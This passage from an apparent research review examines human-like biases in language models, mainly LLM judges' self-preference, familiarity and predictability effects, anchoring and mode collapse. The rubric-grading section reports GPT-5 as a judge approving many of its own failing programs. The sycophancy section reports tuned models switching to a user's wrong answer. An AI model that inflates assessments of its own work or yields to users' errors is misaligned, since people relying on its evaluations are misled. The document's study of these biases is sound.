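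Oasst-pythia-12b does not fit well with the idea that judges prefer their own answers because they are familiar. It favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative. This is not a clear counterexample, because the model was weak, and the measure that inflates the scores of strong models can lower those of weak ones. However, the analysis is correlational and leaves out the model with the strongest apparent self-preference.

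### Four reasons to prefer one answer

Suppose two models explain why bread goes stale faster in a fridge. A judge wrote answer A and another model wrote answer B. The prompt labels them "your own answer" and "another model's answer", and the judge scores A two points higher. An experimenter could change one thing at a time to find out why:

| Version of the comparison | A's lead over B | Reduction | Likely cause of the reduction |
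|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with labels | 2.0 | | |
| Labels removed | 1.6 | 0.4 | Displayed label |
| A's style disguised, with the same content and perplexity | 1.3 | 0.3 | Recognition of its own style |
| A reworded to be as unpredictable as B, with the same content | 0.9 | 0.4 | Predictability |

The remaining 0.9 may be due to quality. Perhaps A explains that starch recrystallises faster in the cold, while B mentions only that fridges are dry. If human experts also rate A 0.9 higher, quality accounts for all of it. If they rate A 0.5 higher, something else, such as A's length, accounts for the other 0.4.

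The causes are harder to separate in real experiments than in this invented example. Changing an answer's style usually changes its perplexity too, and awkward rewording can make the answer worse. The causes can also strengthen one another, and then the size of each reduction depends on the order of the changes. Most studies therefore isolate only one or two causes.

### Judges from the same family

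In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of answers from all four families. No judge saw its own answers, but some answers came from a different-sized model in its family. Every judge saw every pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments.

A simple measure of family preference, a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others, mixes bias with answer quality. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620 of the available support and the other families' answers 0.460, an apparent preference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, which on this measure suggests no preference.

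Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' support for the same answers. Support from the other three judges averaged 0.544 for Qwen's answers and 0.421 for Yi's. The Qwen and Yi judges each supported their own family's answers by 0.076 more than that. All four judges favoured their own family, by an average of 0.067. Controlling for quality with blind human ratings did not reduce the effect.

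They also measured how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for others, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. When they added this measure to their statistical model, the family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116. Sharing a family with the judge multiplied an answer's odds of support by about 1.35 before the adjustment and 1.12 after it.

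The 61 per cent fall in the coefficient does not mean that predictability causes 61 per cent of the bias. Models in a family probably have similar training data and similar criteria for a good answer, which could make an answer both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be preferred. Awuni and colleagues point out that a direct test would have to change predictability while holding quality fixed. Their result is still the best evidence here that predictability is related to a preference that quality alone does not explain.

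*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared models at several stages of training as writers and as judges of stories. Training after the base-model stage made their writing more predictable but barely moved their judgments towards predictable writing. If predictability were the main influence on those judgments, one might expect a larger shift.

The wording of the question also mattered. When asked at one stage of its training whether an intact story or a scrambled one was more creative, a model called Zephyr chose the scrambled one 87 per cent of the time. Scrambled text is highly unpredictable, so a judge does not favour low perplexity on every criterion.

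### Self-preference at matched predictability

In rubric-based grading, a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two benchmarks with criteria that a program can check. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has tests that code must pass. For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, they used the majority verdict of five models as the standard.

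The study measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. The self-preference ratio is this error rate on the judge's own answers divided by its average error rate on answers from unrelated models. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 code tests that its own programs had failed, or 38 per cent. Its average rate for programs by unrelated models was 1.9 per cent, so its ratio was about 20. Most judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2 on the same benchmark.

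GPT-5's mistakes may be subtler than other models' and harder for any judge to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15, except among the easiest programs, where it was zero. But the high ratios may not reflect a preference, since a model that misunderstands a problem may write faulty code and then approve it because of the same misunderstanding.

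To test the familiarity explanation, they divided the answers that each of nine judges saw into four groups by perplexity. If predictability explains self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 among answers of similar predictability. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer. The table shows the ratio for the most predictable quarter of answers, with 95 per cent intervals, and then for answers that the judges did and did not recognise as their own.

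| Benchmark | Most predictable quarter | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) | 1.88 | 0.72 |

Self-preference remained in this group on LiveCodeBench and, barely, on HealthBench, so predictability does not seem to fully explain it there. It was absent on IFEval, as the familiarity explanation predicts. The other three groups contained too few of the judges' own answers to be informative. This group is also broad, with a quarter of all answers, so a judge's own answers may still have been more predictable than the others in it.

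Recognition separated the ratios more clearly, especially for code. But the cause could run the other way, if judges tend to say they wrote answers that look good to them. Recognised answers may also be more predictable. Pombal and colleagues did not compare recognition and perplexity together, so they could not rule this out.

### True and false labels

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having models select sentences instead of writing them. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and each did this 30 times. All ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. The models had recognisable tastes, since a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, against 10 per cent by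 chance.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same ratings. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

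In a second experiment, the judges rated selections labelled either as their own or as another language model's. Half the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, regardless of which model had made them. Six judges raised their ratings for one label and lowered them for the other, while the others' ratings mostly changed in one direction. The true source made a difference of only 0.02 points. This is not independent evidence against self-preference, because Chae and colleagues had chosen pairs that the judge had already rated about equally.

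The labels also affected ratings of research proposals. A proposal labelled as the judge's own scored 0.20 points higher overall on a ten-point scale and 0.24 points higher for novelty, but 0.12 points lower for feasibility. Predictability cannot explain these differences, since the text was the same under both labels.

Chae and colleagues also argue that their first experiment counts against familiarity, because a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. This argument is less convincing because they did not measure perplexity, and a set of 20 ready-made sentences in random order may be no more predictable to the model that chose them. The experiment shows that models need not favour their own choices, but it did not test whether they favour predictable prose.

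### What a test of exposure needs

None of these experiments varied how often a judge had been exposed to a text. A test of the mere-exposure effect has to vary this while holding the text's quality fixed, and then measure the judge's preference. Experimenters can vary exposure in the prompt or in training.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, varied familiarity by repeating a statement in the prompt. They told models to act as social media users and showed them five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated each of 100 statements in turn, so differences in quality cannot explain the results. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements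 than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues describe Qwen's pattern as a mere-exposure effect, because all its ratings rose, and Gemma's as an illusory truth effect, because its truth rating rose most. Gemma's other ratings rose too, so the distinction is not so clear. Interest and sentiment, the ratings closest to liking, rose in Gemma and Qwen but fell in Llama and GPT-5-nano, so these four small models do not share a general preference for repeated text.

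Even the positive results may not be due to exposure alone. The models could comment on each post or share it, so a model that had praised a statement several times may have been staying consistent with its own replies. The researchers also compared five appearances only with none, so a single appearance might have been enough. A better experiment would show the statements without asking for a response and include some that appeared only once.

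Exposure during training is closer to what the familiarity explanation assumes. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used OLMo models, whose training data is public, to count how often names appeared in that data. The models' judgments of popularity followed these counts more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia. The study measures exposure directly, but it shows only a correlation, and judging something popular is different from preferring it. The finding resembles the availability heuristic more than the mere-exposure effect.

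*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models' scores for single words with the words' frequency in English. For a prompt about the "best" thing, all ten models tended to score common words higher. This may be partly because positive words are more common in English, a problem that also affected Zajonc's word counts. After adjustment for this, the link with frequency was significant in only two of the ten models for "best", but in eight for "worst". Some link may remain, but it depends heavily on the prompt.

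A controlled training experiment could use Zajonc's method of rotating words among frequencies. Researchers could write 120 short reviews of invented products and train four copies of the same model. Each copy's training data would contain 30 of the reviews 100 times each, 30 ten times, 30 once and 30 not at all, with the groups rotated so that every review appears at a different frequency for each copy. The copies would then rate all the reviews in new conversations, without labels.

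For each review, the exposure effect is the rating from the model copy trained on it 100 times minus the rating from the copy never trained on it. Both copies rate the same review, so its quality cannot explain the difference. The training text must not praise the reviews or place them beside good scores, or the models could learn that the reviews are well regarded as well as learning their wording. Researchers should also measure each review's perplexity under each copy and test whether that copy recognises it.

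They could then compare the repeated reviews with new ones that are equally predictable. If both get the same ratings after allowing for quality, predictability is probably enough to explain the preference. If the repeated reviews still get higher ratings, exposure also has an effect, perhaps through recognition.

### Adjusting for likelihood

Ohi and colleagues tried to reduce likelihood bias by changing the examples in the judge's prompt. They searched human-rated texts for those on which the judge had shown the most bias, such as a predictable text that it had scored too high, and put eight of them in the prompt with their human scores. The comparison prompt had eight randomly chosen examples, so only the choice of examples differed. The table shows overall results for both tasks, where agreement is the rank correlation with human scores.

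| Task and judge | Bias before | Bias after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to text, GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Data to text, Llama 2 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Grammar, GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar, Llama 2 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The method nearly eliminated Llama's bias on one task, but the other reductions were small. Only GPT-3.5's improvement in agreement on the first task was clearly significant. Difficult examples may teach a judge more about the grading standard, so the gain in agreement need not come from the reduction in bias. The method also requires human ratings and makes the prompt longer, which is a problem when the texts are long.

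Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving less weight to any judge for which the text is very predictable, but they did not test this. One possible rule is to make the weights proportional to perplexity. If three judges score an answer 9, 7 and 7, and their perplexities for it are 2, 4 and 4, the weighted average is 7.4 instead of 7.7. But a medical answer may be predictable to a model because the model is good at medicine, in which case this rule would give the most weight to the judges least able to assess it.

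Averaging over judges can help even without such weights. In Pombal and colleagues' study, a majority vote of five judges reduced the self-preference ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to about 4. Some self-preference remained, partly because different judges often make the same mistakes.

Scoring each quality separately may also help. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, report that it reduced self-preference by 31.5 per cent on average. They compared answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale, and subtracted a baseline that excluded the judge's own answers. This comparison controls for quality only as well as those two models can measure it. If they also favour predictable text, the more predictable answer in a closely scored pair may be the worse one.

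Awuni and colleagues recommend using likelihood more modestly, by recording how predictable each judge finds each answer and treating a large gap between families as a warning. Automatically subtracting the effect of predictability from the scores would be risky because human experts also give predictable answers higher scores, particularly for fluency. A full correction would therefore remove some of what the judge gets right.

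## Where a model's human-like biases come from

A language model could acquire a human-like bias in at least three ways. It could imitate text by people who had the bias. Developers could train it on ratings from people who had it. Or the bias could result from next-token prediction itself, even if none of the writers or raters had it.

### What each explanation predicts

The simplest explanation is that models imitate biases in their training text. If house valuations in that text lean towards the asking price, a model that predicts the text well will produce valuations that lean the same way. Human ratings are another possible source of bias, but they are used only during instruction tuning. The supervised fine-tuning stage uses example responses instead of ratings, so only the preference training that usually follows can pass on the raters' tastes directly.

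Next-token prediction can give a model a human-like bias even when there is no human bias for it to copy. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models trained on Internet text would be sensitive to the probability of word sequences even in tasks where probability should not matter, such as forming an acronym from a list of words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that experiments across a range of models and tasks support this prediction, with models doing better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text.

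A model could learn something like anchoring from its training text. An article that asks whether a bridge is longer than 900 metres is usually about a bridge of roughly that length. A model that has learned this pattern will make answers near 900 more probable, which is sensible for most articles but wrong when the number is random. Next-token prediction explains a model judge's preference for predictable text less directly, because giving a text a high probability is different from giving it a high score. But a model that handles unusual input less well may miss the merits of an unusual essay.

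| Source of the bias | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Models trained on different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of biased text | Has the bias | Keeps it unless tuning removes it | Less bias if the writers were less biased |
| Biased human ratings | Lacks the bias | Gains it during preference training | Bias changes with the ratings |
| Next-token prediction | Has the bias | Keeps it unless tuning removes it | Bias remains even if the writers were unbiased, and favours whatever is common in the data |

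Comparing a base model with its tuned version can show whether human ratings are necessary for a bias to appear, but not whether the bias comes from imitating human text or from next-token prediction itself. Separating those two explanations would require a model trained on text by people who had ignored irrelevant numbers, and enough of that text would be hard to collect.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

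Early comparisons gave different results. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that three biases in reasoning and decision-making were stronger in instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) contrasts this with a finding by Hagendorff and colleagues that intuitive biases in earlier GPT models were weaker or absent in ChatGPT.

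Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the influence of pretraining from that of fine-tuning by swapping fine-tuning data between two models. OLMo-7B is normally fine-tuned on a collection of example responses called Tulu-2, and T5-11B on one called Flan. They trained each model on each collection three times, with different random seeds, which gave 12 tuned models. They then scored each one on 32 biases by comparing its answers with and without a biasing element in the prompt. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answers shifted in the direction expected of people.

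Itzhak and colleagues tested whether biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning by checking which models had more similar sets of bias scores, those with the same base or those tuned on the same data. They used the silhouette score, which compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the groups overlap. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. In six tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral released by other developers, a more detailed comparison gave 0.096 for the base model and 0.014 for the fine-tuning data.

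Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. They do not calculate what share of the bias it causes, and the silhouette scores do not measure that share. The models also group only loosely by base model. Two models with the same base were on average only 11 per cent closer together than two with different bases (a distance of 1.183 against 1.327). Two models with the same fine-tuning data were 4 per cent closer together than two with different data.

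Anchoring is among the 32 biases. In one test, a manager decides what percentage of some equipment to allocate to a project. The biasing prompt opens with a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The table shows the average anchoring score for each combination, with the range over the three seeds.

| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
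| OLMo-7B | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.14) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| T5-11B | 0.18 (−0.01 to 0.29) | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.19) |

Itzhak and colleagues count a score within 0.088 of zero as no bias. By that standard, T5 showed anchoring on average after both kinds of tuning, and OLMo showed none on average after either, which fits their conclusion. But the scores of the three T5 models tuned on Tulu-2 differed by up to 0.30, which is more than the difference between any two averages in the table, so the anchoring scores alone would be weak evidence.

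The fine-tuning data mattered more for some other biases. For example, OLMo's halo-effect score was 0.31 after fine-tuning on Tulu-2 and 0.12 after fine-tuning on Flan. None of the 32 tests covers the mere-exposure effect or a preference for predictable text, so the study doesn't show where a judge's familiarity bias comes from.

OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the influence attributed to pretraining includes the effect of every difference between the two base models. Both collections consist of example responses, so the swap did not test the influence of human ratings.

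The word "planted" may also be too strong, since the base models barely showed some of these biases. One test measured how much a model's judgment of a valid argument depends on whether the conclusion is believable. OLMo's score went from 0.04 before tuning to −0.32 afterwards, and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that the base models had latent biases that tuning brought out. The base models may instead have had no such bias and responded differently to further training.

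### Comparing stages of training

If pretraining alone could produce a bias, base models should show it. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) by adding misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark favouring a wrong answer. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the wrong answer with it. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B switched 11 times and the tuned version about 5,950 times. In three other families, the base model switched less than 4 per cent as often as the tuned one.

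Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, since its base model switched answers 5,580 times and its tuned model about 3,680 times. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have learned to behave like tuned models. In the other families, tuned models switched more than base models, but the difference may be exaggerated. A switch counted only if the model had answered the question correctly without the cue, and base models may have answered fewer questions correctly.

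The base models that Owusu and colleagues tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, already showed numerical anchoring, so this bias does not depend on human ratings. But Llama's tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer seems to come largely from tuning.

A bias in judging can also be present before tuning. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had the base and tuned versions of a Qwen3.5 model assess research proposals. The base version identified only 19.0 per cent of the unsound proposals and the tuned version 19.2 per cent, while both recognised more than 92 per cent of the sound ones. Tuning is therefore unlikely to be the sole cause of this bias towards judging proposals sound. But if Qwen3.5's pretraining data also included text from tuned models, its base version is a poor example of an untuned model.

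In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed one model, Olmo-3-7B, through its training. They asked it to choose a random item from each of 4,442 categories, 30 times per category, and then to choose from each category in 30 everyday situations. After supervised fine-tuning, for example, the model always chose the monarch when asked for a random popular butterfly, and nearly always when asked which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation.

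The base model had a favourite that survived such rewording in 9.8 per cent of categories and one that did not in 8.0 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 10.8 and 25.0 per cent, and at the end of training they were 12.6 and 38.9 per cent. Most of the stable preferences therefore seem to date from pretraining, while tuning mainly adds preferences that depend on the wording. A study that uses only one wording could easily attribute too much to tuning.

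Training on human ratings does not erase what a model learned in pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Llama with reward models built on Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and friendship. The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models on identical ratings, and it was already visible in the base models' probabilities. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* found that reward models favor common words for some prompts, and this bias need not come from the raters.

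### Do human raters prefer typical text?

Tuned models often give nearly the same answer again and again, which researchers call mode collapse. Asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet said California 95 times. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of this to human raters. Citing the mere-exposure effect and research on processing fluency, they argue that people favour typical text and that preference training passes this taste on to the model. They call it typicality bias and express it as a formula for the reward that an answer earns:

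reward = true quality + α × log p_ref

Here p_ref is the probability that the base model gives to the answer, which serves as a measure of typicality. The weight α sets how much extra reward an answer earns for being typical when quality is equal. (The full formula has another term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels out.) Training then maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to p_ref × exp(reward ÷ β). Substituting the formula for the reward gives:

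tuned probability ∝ p_ref^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

If α is zero, equally good answers keep their relative probabilities from the base model. If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1 and the more typical answer becomes relatively more likely. Suppose two equally good jokes have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and α/β is 2. The exponent is 3, so the new probabilities are proportional to 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064. Dividing by their sum, 0.28, gives about 0.77 and 0.23.

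The second joke can still become as probable as the first if its quality is higher by about 1.22 × β. If raters had no taste for typical text, a difference of 0.41 × β would be enough.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the response that was more predictable to a base model had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. A response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in predictability went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

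This is good evidence that raters favour predictable responses, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Helpfulness covers more than correctness. Raters should prefer a clear, complete and relevant answer to a muddled one, and such an answer is also easier to predict from the question. Two responses with the same correctness rating may also differ in accuracy, because rating scales are coarse. The analysis did not adjust for length, which may affect both helpfulness and average predictability.

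A further analysis in *Verbalized Sampling* has the same problem. Five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs from four data sets, but the pairs were not matched for quality. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one data set, so the result from that set cannot be direct evidence about human psychology.

The size of the effect on a tuned model is also uncertain, because the estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. If β were 0.1, α/β would be 0.057, and two such answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would move to about 0.61 and 0.39. For single-token answers, α/β would be 5.7, and the first answer's probability would rise from 0.6 to about 0.94. Typicality bias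 may therefore matter much more for short answers, such as the name of a state, than for long ones, such as a story.

### Later tests

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues proposed asking the model for several answers with their probabilities. This reduced Claude's California answers from 95 to 5 in 100, and in creative writing it made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did no better than asking for all the answers. Both results are weak evidence about the cause, because asking for several different answers should increase variety whatever made the model repetitive.

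A better test is to find the stage of training at which variety disappears, which should be preference training if raters are responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, however, the change came during supervised fine-tuning. After that stage, Zephyr's stories had 24.9 per cent lower surprisal per token, as measured with a base model from another family, and preference training brought no further fall. The two results are compatible, because stories can each be predictable and still differ from one another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce diversity, depending on the model and the data.

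*Is the Judge Its Twin?* also shows how hard it is to separate typicality from quality. Its two authors tried to create pairs of stories that differed in predictability but were equally good, and read eight pairs without knowing which was which. They preferred the more predictable story in six. But three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. In one of the low-scoring stories, a clock was a neon display in one sentence and a metal ball in the next. Eight pairs, half of them chosen for their extreme differences, are too few to measure a general preference, but they show that a reader can favour predictable text for a good reason, such as its coherence. To isolate typicality, raters would need to compare answers that editors had matched for accuracy, clarity and length but that differed in their probability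 under the base model.

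## Does a human bias name fit a language model?

Imitation, human ratings and next-token prediction can each bias a language model, and none of them requires the model to work as a human mind does. Calling the result "anchoring" or "mere exposure" therefore needs an argument of its own. The usual one has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers put the model through the procedure that produces the bias in people.
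2. The model's answers shift in the same way as people's.
3. The shift violates a norm, so it is an error.
4. Therefore, the model has the human bias.

Saying that a language model shows anchoring can mean that its results look like people's or, more strongly, that similar processes produce them. If the processes are similar, much of what psychologists know about anchoring in people should hold for models too. Otherwise, researchers have to test each point again in models.

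Most researchers draw the weak conclusion. Valencia-Clavijo reports shifts in the models' probabilities but denies that these imply human cognitive mechanisms. Bose distinguishes between a model producing a pattern and having the bias. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* puts "mere-exposure effect" in quotation marks and calls its finding reminiscent of the human one. Huang and colleagues go a little further. They suggest that selective accessibility "may offer a partial analogy", though they do not presume an identical process, and they designed one of their remedies to counter the fast, automatic thinking that some psychologists blame for anchoring in people.

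### Is the procedure the same?

The anchoring procedure is easy to copy because people and models can read the same two questions. Exposure is harder to copy, and researchers have used at least four substitutes for it. For example, Stureborg and colleagues used low perplexity, which a sentence can have even if the model has never seen it. The reward-model study used word frequency in English. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* counted actual appearances in the training data, but it measured judgments of popularity rather than liking.

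Bouleimen and colleagues came closest to Zajonc's procedure by repeating a statement in the prompt. But the model still had all five appearances in its context when it rated the statement, whereas Zajonc's participants could not look back at the words. A closer human equivalent would be to hand someone a sheet with the statement printed five times and ask them to rate it while they can still see the sheet. They might reasonably infer that the statement matters, which would not be an effect of mere exposure.

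Giving people and language models identical wording does not guarantee a fair comparison. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a study in which people outperformed language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, added a few examples to the prompts, the models did at least as well as people. Bias experiments can have a similar problem. A prompt that demands only a number leaves many models no room for intermediate steps, while a person can think silently before answering.

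Sometimes an experiment fails to change the condition it is meant to test. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens on GPT-5.1's reasoning, but the model used an average of 116 to 118 tokens under each. A researcher who had not counted the tokens might have concluded that extra reasoning made no difference, even though the model had not reasoned any longer under the higher limits.

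### How similar are the results?

Models usually shift in the same direction as people, but the sizes of the shifts are hard to compare. Valencia-Clavijo found a median shift of 7.17 percentage points between the anchors 10 and 65, compared with 20 points for people in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. The models answered five questions and the people answered a different one, so the comparison is only rough.

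An average can also make a model look more human than it is. Bose puts the typical human anchoring index at about 0.49. In ordinary prompts, gpt-oss-120B had a median index of 0 for textbook facts and 0.95 for invented quantities. Weighting both equally would give an average of about 0.48, almost the same as the human figure, although the model did not behave like a person on either kind of question. Bose points out that people rely partly on the anchor when they have partial knowledge, and that the model lacked this intermediate pattern.

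Models that show anchoring do not necessarily share other human biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested seven models on 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a neutral and a biasing version, and the score was the shift in answers between them divided by the range of the response scale. If the average answer on an 11-point scale moved from 5 to 7 in the direction expected of people, the score would be 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2.

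Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that affected the models in the same direction as it affects people (d = 1.89, based on only five decisions). Four others tended in the opposite direction in all seven models, but only the reversal for framing (the effect of describing the same option as a gain or a loss) was statistically reliable. The models showed no sign of the sixth bias, availability.

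Bose also found an uneven pattern. gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. It agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer in 83.3 per cent of trials when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment, but never when it did not. If models anchored because they imitate human judgment in general, they should show more of the other biases, unless later training had removed them.

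A more detailed comparison is to check whether anchoring and exposure effects respond to the same conditions in models as in people. The table lists six signatures, or characteristic patterns, of these effects in people.

| Human signature | Evidence in people | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors pull estimates both up and down | Strong | Confirmed for estimates and ratings |
| Anchors have less effect on people who know more | Good | Confirmed, but sometimes as a jump from copying to no effect |
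| Anchors have more effect on the same dimension | Fairly good | Not tested directly |
| Warnings reduce anchoring but do not eliminate it | Good | Confirmed in some tests, contradicted in others |
| Liking rises and then falls with repetition | Moderate, mainly for images | Not tested |
| Liking grows without recognition | Weak | Not tested |

The two confirmed signatures are weak evidence that a model anchors the way people do. A model that tended to copy any number in its prompt would also give higher estimates after a high number and lower ones after a low number, and a model that is confident in its own answer is harder to move whatever the process.

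The effect of a shared dimension would be more informative. In eight of the 11 models that Huang and colleagues tested, unrelated numbers anchored answers to a smaller share of questions than numbers the model had compared with the quantity. But the prompts with unrelated numbers also left out the comparison, and the researchers used a different threshold for counting a question as anchored.

An experiment that Chapman and Johnson ran on people would be a better template. Participants considered an anchor in dollars or in years, then said how much money, or how many extra years of life, they would want in exchange for a consumer item. The anchor affected their answers only when both were in the same unit. If a model merely copied numbers, its answers would shift even when the units differed.

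Warnings had mixed results in the negotiation and grading experiments, and even when a warning works, it is unclear why. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model may only be following a request about which text to use, while a person told to ignore a number has to correct for an influence they may not notice.

Experimenters can also remove the anchor completely for a model, which they can't do for a person. Jhang cites work on the difference between telling a model to ignore information and withholding it.

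Bouleimen and colleagues compared five appearances of a statement with none, so their experiment could not show whether the effect rises and then falls with repetition. The statement also remained in the context, which ruled out a test of liking without recognition. The evidence for liking without recognition in people is weak, so its absence in a model would be a poor reason to reject the name.

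### When is the shift an error?

A person may mistake an anchor for a hint, and a language model is more likely to do so. Users normally put information in a prompt because they want the model to use it, and developers train models to respond to what users provide. Giving some weight to an unexplained number therefore usually works. Neither of Bose's results is clearly an error, since the model relied on the anchor only when it had no other information.

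Jhang's comparison of random and reliable sources suggests a norm that does not require anyone to decide how much influence an anchor should have:

source selectivity = anchoring index with reliable source − anchoring index with random source

If the index is 0.6 with the reliable source and 0.1 with the random one, selectivity is 0.5. If it is 0.6 with both, selectivity is zero, and the model is giving random numbers as much weight as supposedly reliable ones, which is an error no matter how much weight a reliable source deserves. But a model that can answer reliably without the numbers can reasonably ignore both and also score zero, so the measure is useful only for questions the model can't reliably answer on its own. Selectivity also doesn't measure accuracy, because the "reliable" numbers in the experiment were wrong by a factor of 1.5.

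### Which human process?

The strong conclusion requires comparing the model's process with the human one, but psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring. "The same process" therefore has no settled meaning, and a model might resemble people under one theory but not another.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* shows how a human bias name can mislead. It tested a prediction from dual-process theory, which attributes many biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can correct. If a model's written reasoning works like deliberation, longer reasoning should reduce bias. The average length of Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning rose from zero to 620 tokens across the settings, but its overall bias did not reliably fall. Across the four model families, reasoning models scored 0.031 higher for bias than comparable models without reasoning, a difference that chance could easily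 explain.

Röseler and colleagues found that time pressure did not reliably increase anchoring in people either. The result for models therefore conflicts with a theory about people more than with people's behaviour, and it does not establish that models anchor differently from people.

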